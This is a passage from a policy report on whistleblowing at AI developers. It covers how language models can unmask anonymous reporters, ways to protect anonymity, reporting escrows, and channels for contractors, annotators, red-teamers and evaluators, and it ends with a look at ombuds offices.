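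The researchers' most relevant test used 15,136 reviews of papers submitted to ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, its score rose to 76% when it had a list of 3,672 possible reviewers to choose from. Some of the actual reviewers weren't on the list, so the highest possible score was 84%.

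These reviewers do much the same work as research staff at AI developers, and a technical criticism of a paper resembles a technical safety report. Fable 5.2 identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated most familiar, but none of those by people who were entirely unfamiliar to it. A scientist with a long list of publications is therefore much easier to recognise than a data annotator who has published nothing. Short texts were also harder to attribute. Among recent short stories and novel excerpts, the model named the writer of 14% of those under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

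An employer could be better at identifying the reporter than these figures suggest, because it has years of messages and documents from all six people that it could give to a model for comparison. Desai and colleagues did not test this.

*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) reports the closest experiment to the six-person case. A model was given the title and abstract of a paper and five possible authors, all working in related areas. It picked the right one 42% of the time, about twice the 20% expected from random guessing. Graduate researchers were right only 11% of the time, which is oddly low, so chance is the fairer comparison. The model relied mostly on what people chose to study. That would help less with a report about one missing test, which all six know about, but it could help if only one of them usually worries about biological risk.

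Identifying people this way is also cheap. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search the web to identify scientists from partly redacted interviews. The agents correctly identified an estimated nine of the 33 they tried. Across the whole project, each search cost between $1 and $4. A skilled investigator could have used the same clues, but few managers would have hired one to trace a single hotline report.

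Rewriting the text with AI helps somewhat. When Desai and colleagues had a model disguise the style of private peer reviews, the accuracy of two other authorship tests fell from about 41% to about 15%. Rewriting worked less well for research papers and stories, because their content revealed more about who wrote them. If someone who works for an AI developer pastes a draft into her employer's chatbot, she could be giving her employer a copy. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes a tool that estimates how easily a text could be traced and suggests safer wording, which would be useful if she could run it on her own computer.

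### What the hotline and the company can each promise

A company that runs hotlines for other firms can promise not to record a caller's number or internet address, and can give her a password so that she can return to answer questions anonymously. OpenAI makes this kind of promise about its Integrity Line when it says it cannot access identifying metadata. The promise covers the connection, but what she writes in her report could still identify her.

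The hotline operator also cannot control the employer's equipment. Psst's *Safe*, the web page for the nonprofit's digital safe, warns visitors on a work computer or network that their employer may already have logged the visit.

Only the employer can promise that nobody will try to identify the reporter. It could forbid managers from asking staff who sent a report, searching access logs to find out, or using a language model to identify the author from the text. OpenAI says it will respect a request for anonymity, but neither its general policy nor SB 53 expressly forbids attempts to identify a reporter.

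A ban would be worth having, but the reporter has to trust the company to enforce it. It also can't stop a manager from immediately recognising her when he reads her report. To prevent that, the compliance team would have to keep the original text from him and give him only the facts he needs. The company could also record every search of its access logs, so that a director could later check whether anyone had tried to identify her.

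### Waiting, generalising and using an intermediary

The engineer could wait until more people know. If a launch review goes to 60 people next month, reporting then would lower the suspicion on her from 50% to 8%. But the public would spend that month using a model that nobody had tested for biological risk, so waiting makes more sense for a long-standing bad practice than for an urgent danger.

She could instead make the report more general, saying that at least one recent launch went ahead without a test the safety framework requires, but not naming the model or the test. If 60 people know of such a gap, her anonymity set immediately grows to 60. Staff at NASA's aviation reporting system remove identifying details for the reporter, but she may have to do this herself if she uses a company hotline.

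*Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (2024) found that replacing details with more general ones protected people better than blanking them out. It also warns that visible redactions may attract attention to a document. Removing names alone achieves much less than people tend to think. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) found in *A False Sense of Privacy* that subtler details can still identify someone, and that stronger mathematical protection made the text considerably less useful.

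A general report from the engineer would give the investigator more work. If the company launched four models this year, someone can check them all in a few days, but if it launched 40, the report may go nowhere. OpenAI warns that it might not be able to investigate reports that are too vague. A general report may also protect her only temporarily, because once the investigator finds the missing test, the manager can guess what the report was about and again narrow the suspects to six.

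An intermediary, such as someone from an ombuds office or an evaluator working inside the company, can raise the topic without revealing that anyone reported it, for example by asking to see the safety tests for every recent launch. The 50% figure assumed the manager was certain that one of the six had spoken up. If he thinks there is only a 30% chance that one of them prompted the request, the probability he assigns to the engineer falls to 30% of 50%, or 15%.

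This makes her much more anonymous, even though the group of people who know the fact hasn't grown, but she must trust the intermediary, who will probably know her name. The intermediary also needs a believable reason to ask for the test records. If he has never shown any interest in them before, the manager will wonder why he wants them now.

### Audits that would have happened anyway

An audit can protect a reporter in a similar way, but only if the company can't tell that a report caused it. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, point out that an organisation may never see a confidential report but does see the auditor arrive. If only a few employees knew about the problem, the auditor's visit can expose whoever reported it.

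One proposal is to choose audits partly at random. The auditor sets a limit, δ, on how much any single report can change the probability of any pattern of audits. Someone watching the audits can then improve their chance of guessing correctly whether a particular report exists by at most δ/2, or five percentage points when δ is 0.1.

Richter and Kusner prove that following the reports some of the time and picking a team at random the rest of the time is hardly better than always picking at random. If one of ten teams has the most reports, random choice misses it 90% of the time, and with δ at 0.1 the mixed method still misses it at least 80% of the time. They get better results by adding random noise to a running count of reports about each team and auditing the team with the highest total. This works well when one team clearly has more reports than the others.

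The method does little for the engineer. One report can change the probability of an audit by at most δ, so hers would raise the chance that an auditor visits her team by no more than ten percentage points. The method hides a single report by limiting its influence, and when only six people know the fact, hers may be the only report.

Audits on a fixed schedule would suit her better. If auditors compare every launch with the safety framework, they will find that the test is missing without any report, and the manager will have no reason to suspect anyone. She could propose such checks openly as a general improvement. But the company would have to pay for audits of many launches with nothing wrong, and an auditor might not reach this one for weeks.

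### Holding a report until others match it

An escrow holds a report until other people make similar ones. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposed it mainly for victims of sexual harassment, many of whom would support an accusation but don't want to make the first one. A victim leaves her complaint with a trusted agent, who forwards it only after receiving an agreed number of complaints about the same person. Nobody who leaves a complaint knows whether there are others, so the later ones are harder to dismiss as copies.

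In one simulation of a university, 10% of victims would complain directly. Adding an escrow that required two matching complaints raised the chance that a harasser would face investigation from 27.3% to 31.2%. About 74% of the complaints in escrow never found a match, and requiring three complaints raised this to 97.1%. When the simulation instead assumed that 70% of victims would complain directly, the escrow slightly reduced the number of investigations, because some people who would have spoken openly used the escrow instead. The inputs came from informally asking professors and students, so the exact figures mean little. The simulation is more useful for showing that an escrow can backfire where people are already willing to speak.

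Ayres and Unkovic also suggest escrows for whistleblowing, especially for problems that several people know about but few report. The missing test seems to be such a problem. Suppose each of the engineer's five colleagues has a 15% chance of using the escrow, the share Ayres and Unkovic assumed for victims who would otherwise stay silent. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.85<sup>5</sup>, or about 56%. If the escrow needs two colleagues besides her, the chance falls to about 16%. If too few colleagues use the escrow, nobody reads her report and the model stays in use.

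A match doesn't make her anonymous either. If the company learns that two of the six have reported, the average chance that any one of them is a reporter rises from one in six to one in three, even if the agent keeps their names secret. She does gain an ally, which makes her harder to dismiss as a lone troublemaker.

### Callisto and Psst

Project Callisto ran an escrow for reports of sexual assault at 13 American universities with more than 100,000 students in total. A victim could have her report released only when a second person named the same attacker. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) cites figures showing that survivors who visited Callisto's website were five times as likely to report as those who did not. The average delay before reporting also fell from 11 months to four. People who visit a reporting website are probably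 already more inclined to report, so Callisto may not have caused all of the difference.

Callisto matched reports by the name of the accused. The engineer doesn't know who approved the launch, so she would have no name to enter. An escrow for AI safety would have to match reports by the model or the kind of problem.

The escrow would also need to keep people from discovering reports against them. An executive could submit a fake report about the missing test to find out whether a real one was waiting. Arun and colleagues designed an escrow that makes this harder. It splits each report among several independent organisations so that no minority of them can read it. Staff register before they have anything to report, and the organisations file decoys at random times to disguise when a real report comes in. When reports match, a designated authority learns the names of everyone who filed them,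 including anyone who filed a fake.

Each person also chooses how many matching reports must exist before hers is released. Arun and colleagues suggest that 50 might suit someone accusing an employer, but six people could never reach that number. The engineer would have to choose a low threshold and accept that the authority will learn her name.

Psst's digital safe fits her situation better. It lets her ask Psst's lawyers for advice immediately, keep a private dated record, or leave the information encrypted until someone else deposits something similar. If she leaves it encrypted, she can tag it with the organisation, the department and the type of concern. Psst's lawyers compare the tags by hand and decrypt the deposits only to confirm a likely match. They then contact each person separately, without telling either who the other is. If the depositors agree to go further, Psst may take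 their combined story to a journalist it trusts, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

So she doesn't need to name a culprit, and she can get legal advice before her employer hears anything. She and her colleague could still decide to do nothing. But she needs that colleague to use the same safe, and a tag as broad as "AI safety" could match her with someone worried about a different problem. Psst's co-founder Jennifer Gibson told TIME that she wants a secure language model to do the matching, so that no human reads a deposit until there is a match. Depositors would then have to rely on the model to recognise when two deposits describe the same event.

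### Proving that the reporter is an insider

Someone who receives an anonymous report can't easily tell whether it came from an employee or a prankster. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (ASML) has built prototypes for Psst that let people prove where they work without giving their names. ASML's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* describes a method that gives the user a unique code to send from her work email. The code is disguised as a grocery list because her employer may keep a copy of the email. A signature that the mail system adds automatically proves that the address is genuine. Another method in the paper uses a browser extension to confirm that her LinkedIn account has a verified work address, without collecting her name.

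Group signatures and ring signatures are more general cryptographic tools. With a group signature, any member of a defined group can sign a message, and anyone can check that a member signed it, but a manager holds a key that reveals which one. With a ring signature, nobody holds such a key, as *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Privacy-Preserving Digital Payment Systems* (2025) explains. *Electronic Reporting Using SM2-Based Ring Signcryption* (Yu, Jie and Li, 2025) presents a ring signature for whistleblowing that can trace malicious reporters. This would deter false accusations, but whoever can trace a malicious reporter may also be able to trace an honest one, so an honest reporter's protection depends heavily on who has that ability.

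*Obscura-PQ* (2026), a design for private payments, includes a proof of how well a ring signature hides the signer. If *t* of the *r* people in the ring help someone trying to identify the signer, the signature lets that person pick out the signer with a probability of at most 1/(*r* − *t*), plus a negligible amount. For a ring of the six people who know about the test, the limit is one in six. If two of the engineer's colleagues help the manager and show him that they didn't sign, the limit rises to one in four.

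But that limit applies only to what he can learn from the signature. He still remembers that she objected, so the suspicion on her starts at 50% and rises to about 63% when he clears the two colleagues. A ring of 3,000 employees wouldn't help much, because the content of the report would still narrow the suspects to the same six people. The signature makes her more credible because it proves that she is an insider, and it doesn't add to the suspicion on her.

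This is also roughly the limit of the "verifiably anonymous process" in the right-to-warn letter. An operator can publish its code and run it on secure hardware that lets users verify which program is running, a technique that ASML proposes for Psst. An employee, or an expert she trusts, could then confirm that the system doesn't record who she is, but no software can prove that a reader won't guess her identity.

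### Questions and credibility

An investigator who can send questions through a hotline will want to know whether the reporter saw the empty test record herself or heard about it from someone else. If she says she saw it, and only she and two colleagues had opened the record, the suspicion that she is the reporter rises from 50% to 71%. If she doesn't answer, the investigator can't tell whether her report is first-hand evidence or a rumour. Each detail she gives to help the investigator can therefore also help identify her.

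A reporter can reveal less about herself by reporting something the investigator can check without trusting her. If she says where the test results should be, he can look for himself, and it hardly matters who she is or how she knows. This wouldn't work if her concern was that the test was too easy, because the investigator would need to assess her reasoning.

Anonymity would also protect the engineer much less than her five colleagues, because she is under 50% suspicion and each of them is under only 10%. She already faces much of the risk of retaliation, so she may be safer making a confidential report to someone outside her management chain, who could later confirm that she made it.

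## Which insiders have no proper channel?

The engineer who noticed the missing biological test is an employee, so she can at least call her company's hotline. A contractor who keeps the launch spreadsheet, a biologist hired for two weeks to attack the model, or a researcher at an outside evaluation organisation could also have noticed that the test was missing. An annotator in Nairobi might have wondered why the answers she usually marks never arrived.

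Annotators who work for vendors have the weakest channels because they often can't reach the developer at all. Evaluators can reach it easily, but a developer that dislikes what they report can cut off their access to its models.

### Contractors inside the developer

Contractors may work alongside employees and see the same test results. LawAI notes that frontier developers often use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations, and that AI companies hire some for long engagements, even in management. Many work through a staffing agency and may have to sign separate confidentiality agreements with the agency and the developer.

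Contractors are also easy to get rid of. A company can punish a contractor by letting the contract run out, usually without giving a reason, whereas punishing an employee requires a decision she can challenge, such as dismissal or demotion.

OpenAI lets its extended workforce use the Integrity Line and forbids retaliation against them. But under a footnote in the misconduct part of its policy, they are supposed to go to their own employer first if the concern doesn't involve OpenAI employees and isn't an emergency. The employer then informs OpenAI "as appropriate". That makes sense for a quarrel between two agency workers. The rule wouldn't stop a contractor from reporting the missing test directly, since OpenAI employees approved the launch.

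The footnote causes more trouble when the problem is the vendor's own work. Suppose a supervisor at a labelling firm tells annotators to meet a quota by approving answers they haven't read, and OpenAI uses some of those labels to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. No OpenAI employee is involved, and nobody would call it an emergency. An annotator who treats this as misconduct has to tell the firm, which would have to admit to its client that it had sold bad data. She could instead call it a safety concern and go straight to OpenAI, because the footnote doesn't apply to safety concerns, but few annotators will read a 13-page policy closely enough to notice this.

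Anthropic wrote its policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) for employees and directors, but also encourages others to report. When AIWI read the December 2025 version, research partners and evaluation organisations seemed able to use the channel, but AIWI could not tell how far the policy covered them or the extended workforce.

California's SB 53 does not cover contractors. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one developer on a long contract might persuade a court that she is an employee, but she would have to do so before she could win a retaliation claim. By contrast, New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and protects people who warn of a danger to the public even if nobody has broken a law.

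### Annotators and moderators who work for vendors

Workers in Nairobi watched and labelled video from Meta's smart glasses so that Meta's AI could learn to interpret what the glasses record. Many of the glasses' owners did not know that people were watching. The workers worked for Sama, a labelling company with headquarters in San Francisco, and two Swedish newspapers published their accounts in late February 2026. "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies," one worker said, according to Fortune (2026). Workers had also seen financial documents, and people using the toilet who did not seem to know they were recording. On 31 March, Kenya's data protection regulator confirmed that it was investigating on its own initiative, HapaKenya (2026) reported.

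Less than two months after the story appeared, Meta ended its contract with Sama. On 16 April, Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 workers in Nairobi, most of whom worked on the Meta contract, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*. Meta said Sama didn't "meet our standards", while Sama said nobody had notified it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo, who co-founded the Africa Tech Workers Movement, accused Meta of retaliating against the workers who spoke out. Meta had not responded to that accusation when The Next Web reported it in *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see*.

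The timing fits Wambalo's explanation, but it also fits Meta dropping a vendor that had embarrassed it. Either way, a ban on dismissing whistleblowers would probably have done little for these workers, because Meta did not employ them and Sama could say that it no longer had work for them. A worker at another vendor who is thinking about speaking up now has to consider that her colleagues could lose their jobs too.

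Confidentiality terms add to the risk. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which wants better pay, mental health care and an end to "draconian non-disclosure agreements". Its members often earn a few dollars a day. Algorithms largely manage their work, so an annotator may have no human supervisor to tell. At an association event in Nairobi in February, many of the speakers did not give their full names. An annotator also may not know which developer a task is for, and then she couldn't write to its hotline even if it accepted her reports.

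American data workers can also be too poor to risk a dispute. In a 2025 survey of 160 data workers by the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and the advocacy group TechEquity, 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and the median reported wage was only $15 an hour. The sample was small, and the union has an interest in the result.

Some data workers have organised or sued:

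- Content moderators in Nairobi formed the African Content Moderators Union in 2023. Problems at Sama led to its creation, according to Mathenge, in *Data Workers Organizing*.
- In the same year, more than 180 moderators sued Meta, Sama and another vendor, Majorel. They alleged that they had lost their jobs for organising and that Majorel had then refused to hire them. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that they could sue Meta in Kenya.
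- More than 100 former workers want accountability for what they describe as exploitative conditions, according to Nabiswa, in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*.
- In September 2025, Wired reported that more than 200 contractors who rated and improved Google's AI products had lost their jobs at the vendor GlobalLogic during a dispute over pay and conditions. Some of them alleged retaliation.
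- In September 2026, the French union CGT and two Kenyan groups served formal notice on Teleperformance, which had bought Majorel. They accuse its Kenyan subsidiary of failing to respect workers' fundamental rights, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

Most of these people complained about pay, trauma or dismissal rather than an unsafe model, so their cases are poor evidence of how often annotators notice safety problems, but they give some indication of what an annotator might expect if she complains about anything. Working conditions and safety can also overlap, as with the quota that leads annotators to approve answers without reading them.

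Annotators have also exposed dangers in models. Business Insider interviewed more than 30 current and former xAI workers in 2025, and 12 said they had come across sexually explicit material, including requests for child sexual abuse content.

### Paid red-teamers

Red-teamers see a model's worst behaviour before the public does. They know how long the developer gave them to test it, and after the launch they can check whether the faults they found are still there. They may be freelance specialists or work for a security firm. When OpenAI set up its Red Teaming Network in 2023, it promised to pay members for their work but warned that projects often came with non-disclosure agreements or stayed confidential indefinitely. Red-teamers who speak out may not be invited back, and they would find it hard to prove that speaking out was the reason.

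Some testers have complained anyway. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times, for its April 2025 report on OpenAI's shrinking safety tests, that testers had found some of the model's dangerous capabilities only after two months. If so, a test lasting a few days would have missed them.

In November 2024, some of the artists testing OpenAI's video generator, Sora, opened it to the public in protest. They objected to testing it without pay and to needing OpenAI's approval before sharing anything they made with it. OpenAI suspended access within hours, including for testers who had taken no part in the protest.

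Developers have built many channels for reporting faults in their models. Anthropic offers outsiders a form for security flaws, cash rewards for finding certain weaknesses, an email address for "jailbreaks" (ways around a model's safeguards) and informal contact with its researchers. These channels help a biologist who gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen. They help her much less if she reports the problem in March and the company launches the model in June without fixing it, because her complaint is then about the company and the channels are meant for technical faults.

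OpenAI's policy is better on paper. It counts gaps in red-teaming as a safety concern and applies to anyone providing services to the company. But outside the EU, it does not mention people who used to do so. The biologist will probably have finished her two weeks of work before the launch, which is when she first has a concern to report.

Researchers who test models without a contract depend on the developer's goodwill. Anthropic's terms for reporting security flaws give it "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith and followed its policy. Even if Anthropic usually gives researchers the benefit of the doubt, a researcher whose findings would embarrass the company can't be sure of getting it.

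### Outside evaluators

Evaluation organisations test models before launch, often under a partnership for which the developer pays nothing. Their staff can see things that a developer's own employees might be reluctant to report. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, list some of them:

- the developer publishes only some of the results
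- someone designed the test in a way that would predictably make the model look less capable
- the developer misrepresents the results to a regulator
- the developer launches a model although the tests showed substantial risks

An agreement with the developer limits what an evaluator can publish. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 because the company had shared sensitive information with METR. METR disclosed this condition, which helped readers judge how independent the report was. Evaluators who work inside a company have different terms, but these also give the developer some control over what becomes public.

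An evaluator that discloses a problem may also lose access to the developer's future models. Suppose it expects to test four models a year for one developer, and finds in January that the company left the worst result out of a public report. If it discloses this and loses access, it can't test the other three. If it keeps quiet, it can tell itself that it will do more good by staying. That argument can be sincere, and it may sometimes be right. But the evaluator could make it again in April, and an evaluator that always accepts it lends the developer credibility while doing very little for the public.

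A developer can retaliate against an outside evaluator without appearing to, by choosing another evaluator, shortening the next test or deciding that it has no time for one. Evaluators seldom have a right to test a model, so they would struggle to show that they had lost anything they were owed.

A single researcher is in a worse position than her organisation. At an organisation as small as METR, her colleagues could lose much of their work if one large developer stopped working with them. Her managers therefore have a reason to discourage her from reporting, even if they have no sympathy for the developer.

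An outside evaluator may have good contacts at the AI developer, and telling them privately about a mistake will often get it fixed. But LawAI points out that SB 53 doesn't protect evaluation providers from retaliation, whether they report a problem or help a government investigation.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | Contractors and paid red-teamers | Vendors' annotators | Outside evaluators' staff |
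|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy | Can use the hotline | Can use the hotline, but should take many misconduct concerns to their employer first | Can use the hotline if they count as providing services |
| Anthropic's RSP policy | Encouraged to report, with unclear protection | Encouraged to report, with unclear protection | Seem able to use the channel, with unclear protection |
| SB 53 | No protection as contractors | No protection from the developer | No protection from the developer |
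| EU whistleblower directive | Protected | Protected | Probably protected, along with their organisation |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Protected if independent contractors | Protected from their own employer | Protected from their own employer |

The EU directive comes closest to solving the evaluator's problem. It protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including those who work for contractors and suppliers. It forbids retaliation, including blacklisting and cancelling a contract for goods or services early. It also protects organisations connected to the reporter through work, so a developer could not lawfully punish an evaluation organisation for a researcher's report.

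But the directive requires a company to open its internal channel only to its own workers, and access for outsiders is optional. It also covers only breaches of EU law, which excludes many disagreements about risk. An annotator in Nairobi who works for a Kenyan vendor on an American model would struggle to use it at all.

The main American proposal, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), was introduced by Senator Grassley and covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Sayidali and colleagues credit this year's defence-bill amendment with extending protection to contractors, but the 2025 bill already covered them. The bill would also stop companies from using a contract, such as a confidentiality agreement, to take away whistleblowers' rights under it.

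The bill defines an employer as whoever pays a person for her work. METR, for example, pays its own researchers. Gitau and colleagues conclude that such a researcher would therefore have no protection from the developer she wants to report. An annotator has the same problem, because the vendor pays her.

The bill protects a report to a company only if it goes to someone at the reporter's own employer. On a plain reading, an annotator employed by a vendor would be protected if she told her supervisor there or a member of Congress, but not if she called the developer's hotline.

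Another proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, would protect employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal AI law, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The draft would do more for evaluators by requiring large frontier developers to hire a licensed outside organisation to audit them and to give it enough access. The auditors would send every audit to a federal agency and could refer violations to the US attorney general or to participating state attorneys general. Because sending a bad result to the government would be routine, a developer could hardly treat it as disloyal.

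The draft also gives auditors immunity from claims over losses caused by a model they have audited, but this immunity does not clearly cover a developer's lawsuit over a breach of confidentiality.

### Opening the developer's hotline

The simplest remedy is to let everyone who works on a model use the developer's own hotline. The developer already pays for it, so the extra cost is mostly for telling people about it and handling their reports. Annotators would need to reach it from a personal phone, in their own language and without a company login. Someone would also have to tell them which developer they are working for.

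Opening a developer's hotline to its vendors' annotators raises a fair concern about volume. Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees and its vendors have 20,000 annotators working on its models. If one person in 100 makes a report each year, the hotline would go from 20 reports a year to 220, and many of the new ones would be about late pay. A compliance team that expected 20 could easily miss a report about a dangerous model.

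A few questions at the start of the form could separate pay disputes from concerns about data or a model's behaviour. The developer would still need more staff to read the reports. It might also prefer not to know about late pay at its vendors, since knowing could make it harder to avoid responsibility. That may be why a company would resist opening its hotline to annotators, but it isn't a good reason to exclude them.

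### Duties that pass down to vendors

A developer can also write protection into its vendor contracts. The contracts could require each vendor to tell workers about the hotline, forbid the vendor to punish anyone who uses it, and state that confidentiality agreements do not cover reports to the developer or a regulator. A pass-through clause, also called a flow-down clause, would require the vendor to put the same terms in its contracts with subcontractors.

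American law already protects employees of federal contractors and subcontractors who report wrongdoing, under a provision that Congress passed in the defence bill for 2013. The contractors must tell their employees about these rights in writing, in the main language of the workforce. Gitau and colleagues cite the provision as a precedent for AI.

They also cite the problems caused by a narrow definition of who is protected. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010. In 2014, the Supreme Court ruled in *Lawson v. FMR* that the law also protects employees of a listed company's contractors. It took 12 years to settle who could use the law, and people who reported in the meantime could not be sure it protected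 them.

Since 2017, France has required its largest companies to plan for serious risks to human rights, health and safety at their subsidiaries and regular suppliers. The plan must include a way for people to report such risks, which the company draws up with trade unions. This law could help annotators at a French-owned vendor, but it covers harm to people and the environment rather than the quality of a safety test.

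These protections are hard to enforce. A vendor can hand out leaflets about the hotline and still let supervisors know that it doesn't want to lose the client. A developer could promise not to end a contract because of a report, but it can nearly always find another reason. Meta said its contract with Sama ended over standards, and under such a promise a court would have had to decide whether that was true. Stricter duties might also lead developers to use fewer vendors in countries where workers are organised.

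### Worker associations

An association can carry a concern to a developer without revealing which member raised it. If it represents thousands of annotators at several vendors, the developer will find it much harder to guess who spoke. It can also notice when people at different firms have received the same troubling instruction. *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) describes a new initiative, Data Workers United, that aims to link data workers across countries. *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* (Omelo and Nyarianya) reports that a court in Kenya has ruled that outsourced workers may join trade unions and benefit from collective agreements at the workplace.

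But no developer has a duty to answer an association's letters. The association's staff may also lack the technical knowledge to judge whether a strange instruction is dangerous, and a member could breach a strict confidentiality agreement just by describing her work to them. Associations would be far more useful as a reporting route if contracts allowed these conversations, which is a good reason for the Data Labelers Association to make reform of non-disclosure agreements one of its main demands.

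### Safe harbours for evaluators

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish someone who follows agreed rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues proposed two for independent researchers who test AI products. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing flaws, or suspend their accounts. An outside party could help judge who qualifies, so that the decision would not be left to the company's "sole discretion".

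Contracted evaluators need further protection because they depend on access that ordinary customers don't have. Their agreements could guarantee a minimum testing period, let them publish how long they had and which restrictions applied, and bar the developer from withdrawing access because of a report. An independent arbitrator could hear disputes.

Gitau and colleagues propose an amendment that would put part of this into law. It would protect any person or organisation that has access under a written agreement to a non-public AI system or related safety information. It would also widen the definition of an employer to include any company whose contract lets it influence the evaluator's work, whether or not it pays the evaluator. An evaluator could then go directly to a federal court if a complaint to the Labor Department wasn't suitable.

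Security is the most serious objection to protecting so many people. A red-teamer may know how to get a model to help with a weapon, and a spy could sign up as a red-teamer. But most of the benefit comes from protecting reports to a regulator, a board or the developer, and a law can do that without protecting publication. Someone making a report can also usually explain that a company ignored a dangerous result without repeating the result.

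Developers might also respond by giving outsiders less access. Most outside testing is voluntary, and a company that can't easily drop an evaluator may decide not to take one on. Compulsory audits, as in the Great American AI Act, would prevent developers from refusing. Auditors would still take some risk by reporting a developer, because it could replace them with friendlier ones. Appointing auditors for a fixed term of several years, or letting the government assign them, would make replacing them harder.

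## Would an ombuds office help?

The engineer who noticed the missing biological test can report it to several places, but she may not be ready to. She doesn't know how much the gap matters, which office to tell or what her manager would do if he found out. An organisational ombuds is a neutral person she could talk to in confidence. The ombuds would help her understand her options and could raise the problem with senior leaders without naming her, but wouldn't investigate it or decide who was right.

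An organisational ombuds represents nobody, although the word comes from the Swedish for "representative". An organisational ombuds also lacks some powers that public ombudsmen have to look into complaints against government bodies. US universities began opening ombuds offices around the time of the campus unrest of the 1970s. Many companies opened theirs partly to encourage staff to report misconduct without fear, according to the American Bar Association's *Resolution 503* (2026).

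| Office | Takes formal reports | What it can do about a problem | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational ombuds | No | Advise, mediate and alert leaders | Destroys them |
| Company hotline | Yes | Pass the report to investigators | Keeps them |
| Human resources | Yes | Investigate and recommend discipline | Keeps them |
| Public ombudsman | Yes | Investigate and criticise publicly | Keeps them |

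### The four principles

The International Ombuds Association (IOA), a professional body with almost 900 members, sets four principles for the job:

- Independence means that the ombuds reports to the top of the organisation, controls the office's budget and has no other role that could conflict with this one.
- Impartiality means taking no side. He can help the engineer plan what to say to her manager, but he won't argue her case.
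- Informality means that he makes no business decisions and conducts no formal investigations. Nobody has to visit him before using another channel.
- Confidentiality means that he reveals neither who came nor what they told him, apart from a few exceptions.

The principles depend on one another. An investigator has to keep evidence and put allegations to the accused, so an ombuds who also ran investigations couldn't promise visitors confidentiality. The IOA's latest draft standards would stop an organisation from claiming to follow them while leaving some out, according to Ombuds Blog's *IOA Seeks Feedback on Final Draft of Standards of Practice* (2026). But nobody regulates who uses the title. The IOA can withdraw certification from an ombuds who breaks the rules, but people can practise without it. An AI developer could therefore call a compliance officer an ombuds, and staff would have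 to read the office's charter to find out.

### One visit, step by step

The engineer would do well to make the appointment from her own phone, because an ombuds may use the company's email and calendar. The International Ombuds Association's *An Overview of Ombuds Confidentiality* (2023) recommends that the ombuds open every visit by explaining what he will keep private and what he might have to disclose, then ask the visitor to confirm that she understands. If someone later demands his notes, this routine may help him persuade a court that he and the visitor had an implied contract to keep the conversation private.

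She then describes the empty test record and what her manager said about the launch date. The ombuds may know nothing about biological tests, but he can ask what she saw herself, what she wants to happen and what she is afraid of. *Working Definition of an Organizational Ombuds* (Hedeen and Rowe, 2026) describes the job partly as helping information get "where it needs to go". He might suggest that she ask the person who keeps the test records, put a more precise question to her manager, see a lawyer or call the hotline. He could also offer to raise the matter himself.

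That last option normally requires her permission. Under the model law in the American Bar Association's resolution, the ombuds needs her express agreement to act on her individual problem, unless he can act without exposing her or an exception to confidentiality applies. He can refuse even if she agrees. She should ask him what he might do without her permission, because only six people know about the test and he could easily underestimate how quickly her manager would recognise her.

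Suppose she agrees. The ombuds tells the chief operating officer that some staff aren't sure who checks that all required tests are complete before a launch, and suggests looking at the last few launches. If two other visitors have mentioned similar gaps, he can truthfully describe a pattern, which is harder to dismiss and protects all three. If her manager asks the ombuds whether she has visited, he neither confirms nor denies it.

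Afterwards the ombuds destroys his notes, so nobody can steal them or demand them in a lawsuit. But if the company dismisses the engineer six months later, he will have no record that she raised the problem, and he would resist testifying about it. She therefore needs to keep her own dated record, within the company's rules on confidential information.

### Why telling an ombuds is not reporting

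In law, a company is "on notice" of a problem once it has officially been told, and it may then have a duty to act. An employee who reports harassment to human resources usually puts the company on notice, but telling a properly set up ombuds office doesn't, because the ombuds has no authority to receive complaints on the company's behalf.

So the engineer could have a helpful conversation with the ombuds and still not have reported anything. The company would have no duty to look for the missing test, and she probably couldn't claim SB 53's monthly updates. She may not have legal protection from retaliation either, because California's older whistleblower law covers internal reports to someone with power to correct the problem, and an ombuds is deliberately given none. The IOA's draft standards would require companies to forbid retaliation against people who use the office, but she would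 then be relying on her employer's promise.

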